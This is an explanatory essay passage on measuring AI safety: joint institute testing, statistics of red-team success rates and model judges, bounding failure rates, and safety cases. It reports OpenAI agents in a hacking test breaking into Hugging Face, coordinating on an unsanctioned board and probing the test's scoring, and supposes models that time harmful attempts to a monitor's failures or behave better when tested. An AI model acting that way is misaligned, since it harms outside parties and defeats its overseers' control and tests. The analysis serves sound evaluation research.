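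Government AI institutes in several countries have tried running common tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes held a first trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in November 2024. In a later exercise led by Singapore, institutes tested two open models in ten languages, and both people and a language model marked the answers. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The human and model marks differed often enough that the institutes advised keeping people involved. Such trials are worthwhile because, as the *Singapore Consensus* notes, simple design choices can greatly change the results of tests of a system's values.

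In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research all published reports on the accident, interpreting the same behaviour. According to Fortune's coverage that month, the reports found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. According to METR's report, the agents were supposed to be isolated but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board.

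A reader needs little theory to accept these counts. METR also suggested a motive: the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. A reader could accept the counts but doubt the motive, which is a claim about what drives a network's behaviour. OpenAI was investigating its own system, so it mattered that outsiders published their own interpretations. But all three interpretations concern the same incident, so they are not independent observations and cannot show how often such incidents would happen.

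### Why success rates often cannot be compared

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals they got the model to comply with. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of these rates mean very little, for reasons that a larger sample would not fix.

Some rates count different things. Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded against a Llama 2 model 89 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for an older method. For the older method, they judged one answer to each request. For their own, they collected 392 answers to each request and judged the most promising one. If a model complies with a request only once in 100 tries, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

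1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

A comparison made this way cannot show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

The average success rate for single tries doesn't predict the rate over many tries either. A model that always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 80 has the same single-try rate, 20 per cent, as a model that complies with every request 20 per cent of the time. But if someone tries each request 49 times, the share of requests the model complies with at least once stays at 20 per cent for the first model and rises to almost 100 per cent for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they reran part of the experiment. Changing the model's settings hardly affected the rate for single tries, except at the most random settings, but greatly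 affected the rate for the best of 49.

Chouldechova and colleagues also checked how much a sophisticated attack adds to simply repeating a request. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 attacks, counting a success if any of about 50 tries worked, and the best had a success rate of 0.88 against one Llama 2 model. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the unaltered requests 50 times each, the rate was 0.83. They used a different judge, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but sophistication appears to add less than the original study suggested.

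Other problems come from the requests. Chu and colleagues used 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules, including ten about politics. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that complying would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of those ten. They considered seven borderline and two harmless. A high success rate on such requests may show only that the model is helpful.

Finally, somebody has to judge the answers, and usually it is another language model. If α is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

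reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that it recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Here are two equally safe systems whose answers the judge marks with the same overall accuracy:

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
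| System B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

System B looks considerably more dangerous only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers. In practice, researchers have found that two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, and rarely made that mistake with other models. People can correct for this by checking a sample of answers from each system and estimating both error rates. For system B the corrected figure is (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 0.50. The correction takes work, but it requires no theory of how either network operates.

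Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to red-teaming that aims only to find faults. A single dangerous answer proves that the model can give one, even if the attack rarely succeeds. But if a red team finds nothing, its report is much harder to interpret.

### Showing that something will not happen

That difficulty is the basis of the best argument that safety research needs more than shared methods. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that capabilities researchers show that a system can do something, whereas safety researchers have to show that it will not do something, even when somebody tries to make it. Safety researchers also have to put a limit on the worst case, while capabilities researchers mostly report average performance.

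Simple statistics show how much harder the safety claim is. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. For a system that handles a million requests a day, that would be 3,000 failures daily. To lower that limit to one in a million, an assessor would need about three million trials without a failure. Navaie says that aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Supporting that figure by flying alone would take three billion hours, or some 340,000 years. He offers it as an analogy, not as a target for AI, because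 nobody has the accident records or the list of possible failures that such a number requires.

The formula also gives too low a limit for AI, because the trials are rarely independent. A thousand requests may be 50 wordings of each of 20 ideas. If all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the assessor has run only 20 independent trials, and the limit is about 14 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

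The calculation is even less reliable when there is an adversary. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to one request in a million. A random sample of 1,000 requests will almost certainly miss it. Someone who finds that request by searching can reuse it and share it, so for the people who have it, the failure rate is close to 100 per cent. The failure rate on random requests is a poor guide to how long that search would take. The statistics can also mislead if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, because the tests then don't represent the cases that matter.

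The contrast between the two fields is less sharp than Navaie makes it. Showing that a model will not do something is harder than showing that it can, and safety researchers have to do the former more often, but both fields make both kinds of claim. An engineer whose agent manages a company's accounts has to show that it will not delete them, and a safety researcher needs only one good example to show that a model can deceive its users.

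Navaie thinks safety claims need hostile checking by people who did not make them, and he ran a small pilot to see how common this is. He looked at ten papers on AI alignment: four on RLHF, three on red-teaming and safety tests, two on interpretability and one on robustness. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red team's study of its main claim.

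Finding no such checks in ten papers is itself a case of finding nothing in n trials. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 30 per cent, and the more careful formula that Navaie uses gives a range from 0 to 27.8 per cent, so more than a quarter of alignment papers could be citing such checks. Navaie infers that the practice cannot be common, which is reasonable if the ten papers are typical, but he alone classified them. Other teams also usually replicate a study after it comes out, too late for the original paper to cite them. He did not apply the same test to capabilities papers, so the pilot isn't evidence that safety researchers check one another less. He describes the figures as indicative and is preparing a larger study in which two people will classify at least 30 papers.

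### The safety case

In other industries, companies that must show something will not happen do so with a safety case. Its author breaks the main claim, that the system is safe for a stated use, into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that somebody can inspect. A test result may be part of that evidence, but the author also has to state why it supports the claim. That reason is assumption A, which a score alone does not include.

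The nuclear power industry has a mature method for arguing that a system is safe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects designers to show that a new reactor's core would suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing this by experience would take 30,000 years of trouble-free operation, so engineers calculate it instead. They list the events that could start an accident, follow each one through the safety systems that should stop it, and estimate how often all of those systems would fail together.

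Suppose a pipe breaks once in 100 years, and each of two emergency pumps fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail after a break once in a million years. But if a flood or another common cause disables both pumps in one of every 1,000 breaks, that adds an accident every 100,000 years, which is ten times the original risk. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami disabled most of the backup generators together. Even when the physics is well understood, a safety case can fail because its author overlooked a connection between failures.

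The researchers who want to use the safety case as a boundary object compare making one for a very advanced AI system today to estimating a reactor's risk without nuclear physics. Others have tried to work out which arguments can be made now. In a 2024 framework, Clymer and colleagues distinguish several arguments, three of which bear most directly on the question of theory.

| Argument | Typical evidence | What it has to assume |
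|---|---|---|
| The system is unable to do the harm | It fails tests of the dangerous skill, even with expert help | The testers got the best out of it |
| Controls would stop the harm | Red teams fail to get past monitors and other restrictions | The system is no better than the red team at evading them |
| The system would not do the harm even if it could | Its behaviour and internal activity show no sign of harmful aims | It behaves the same way when nobody is testing it |

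An argument from inability requires the least theory. If a model cannot complete the easy steps of a dangerous task, an assessor has good grounds to rule out the whole task without knowing how the network learned. But the argument stops working as models improve, as Anthropic found with its speed-up test.

Controls let people argue more about safety without a theory of deep learning, because engineers understand passwords, permissions and logs better than they understand neural networks. As with the two pumps, the difficulty is whether failures are independent. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task out of 1,000 and a monitor misses one attempt in 100. If these are independent, harm gets through in one task out of 100,000. If the model makes its attempts only when the monitor is likely to miss them, the figure could be as high as one in 1,000. Unlike a pump, a capable model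 might time its attempts to coincide with the monitor's failures, so red teams have to estimate how well it could do so.

An assessor who can no longer argue that a model is unable to do harm, or that controls would prevent it, has to argue that the model would not do harm even if it could. The lack of a theory matters most for this argument, because clean test results support it only if the assessor knows how training shapes behaviour in untested situations. Proponents of "guaranteed safe" AI hope to replace such knowledge with a mathematical proof that the system's actions stay within stated limits. They would need a good enough model of the world the system acts in, and for an open-ended assistant, that may be as hard to develop as a theory of deep learning.

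One reply is that people have often made things safe before they understood them. Doctors used anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked. Navaie also uses medicine as a comparison, since clinical trials make claims about treatments more reliable even though they cannot cover every kind of patient. These are good precedents for harms that are limited and frequent enough to count. But doctors learned the safe doses partly from patients who died, and an assessor who fears a catastrophe cannot learn that way.

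The dispute therefore depends a good deal on which claim a safety case is meant to support. A company can argue today that a particular model, with particular restrictions, cannot do a particular kind of harm. It cannot yet make an equally strong case that a much more capable model will behave well wherever people use it. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests could establish such a claim. He proposes a code of eight research principles, including releasing enough material for others to check a result and commissioning at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim. He says the code would make claims easier to audit but would not certify that any system is safe.
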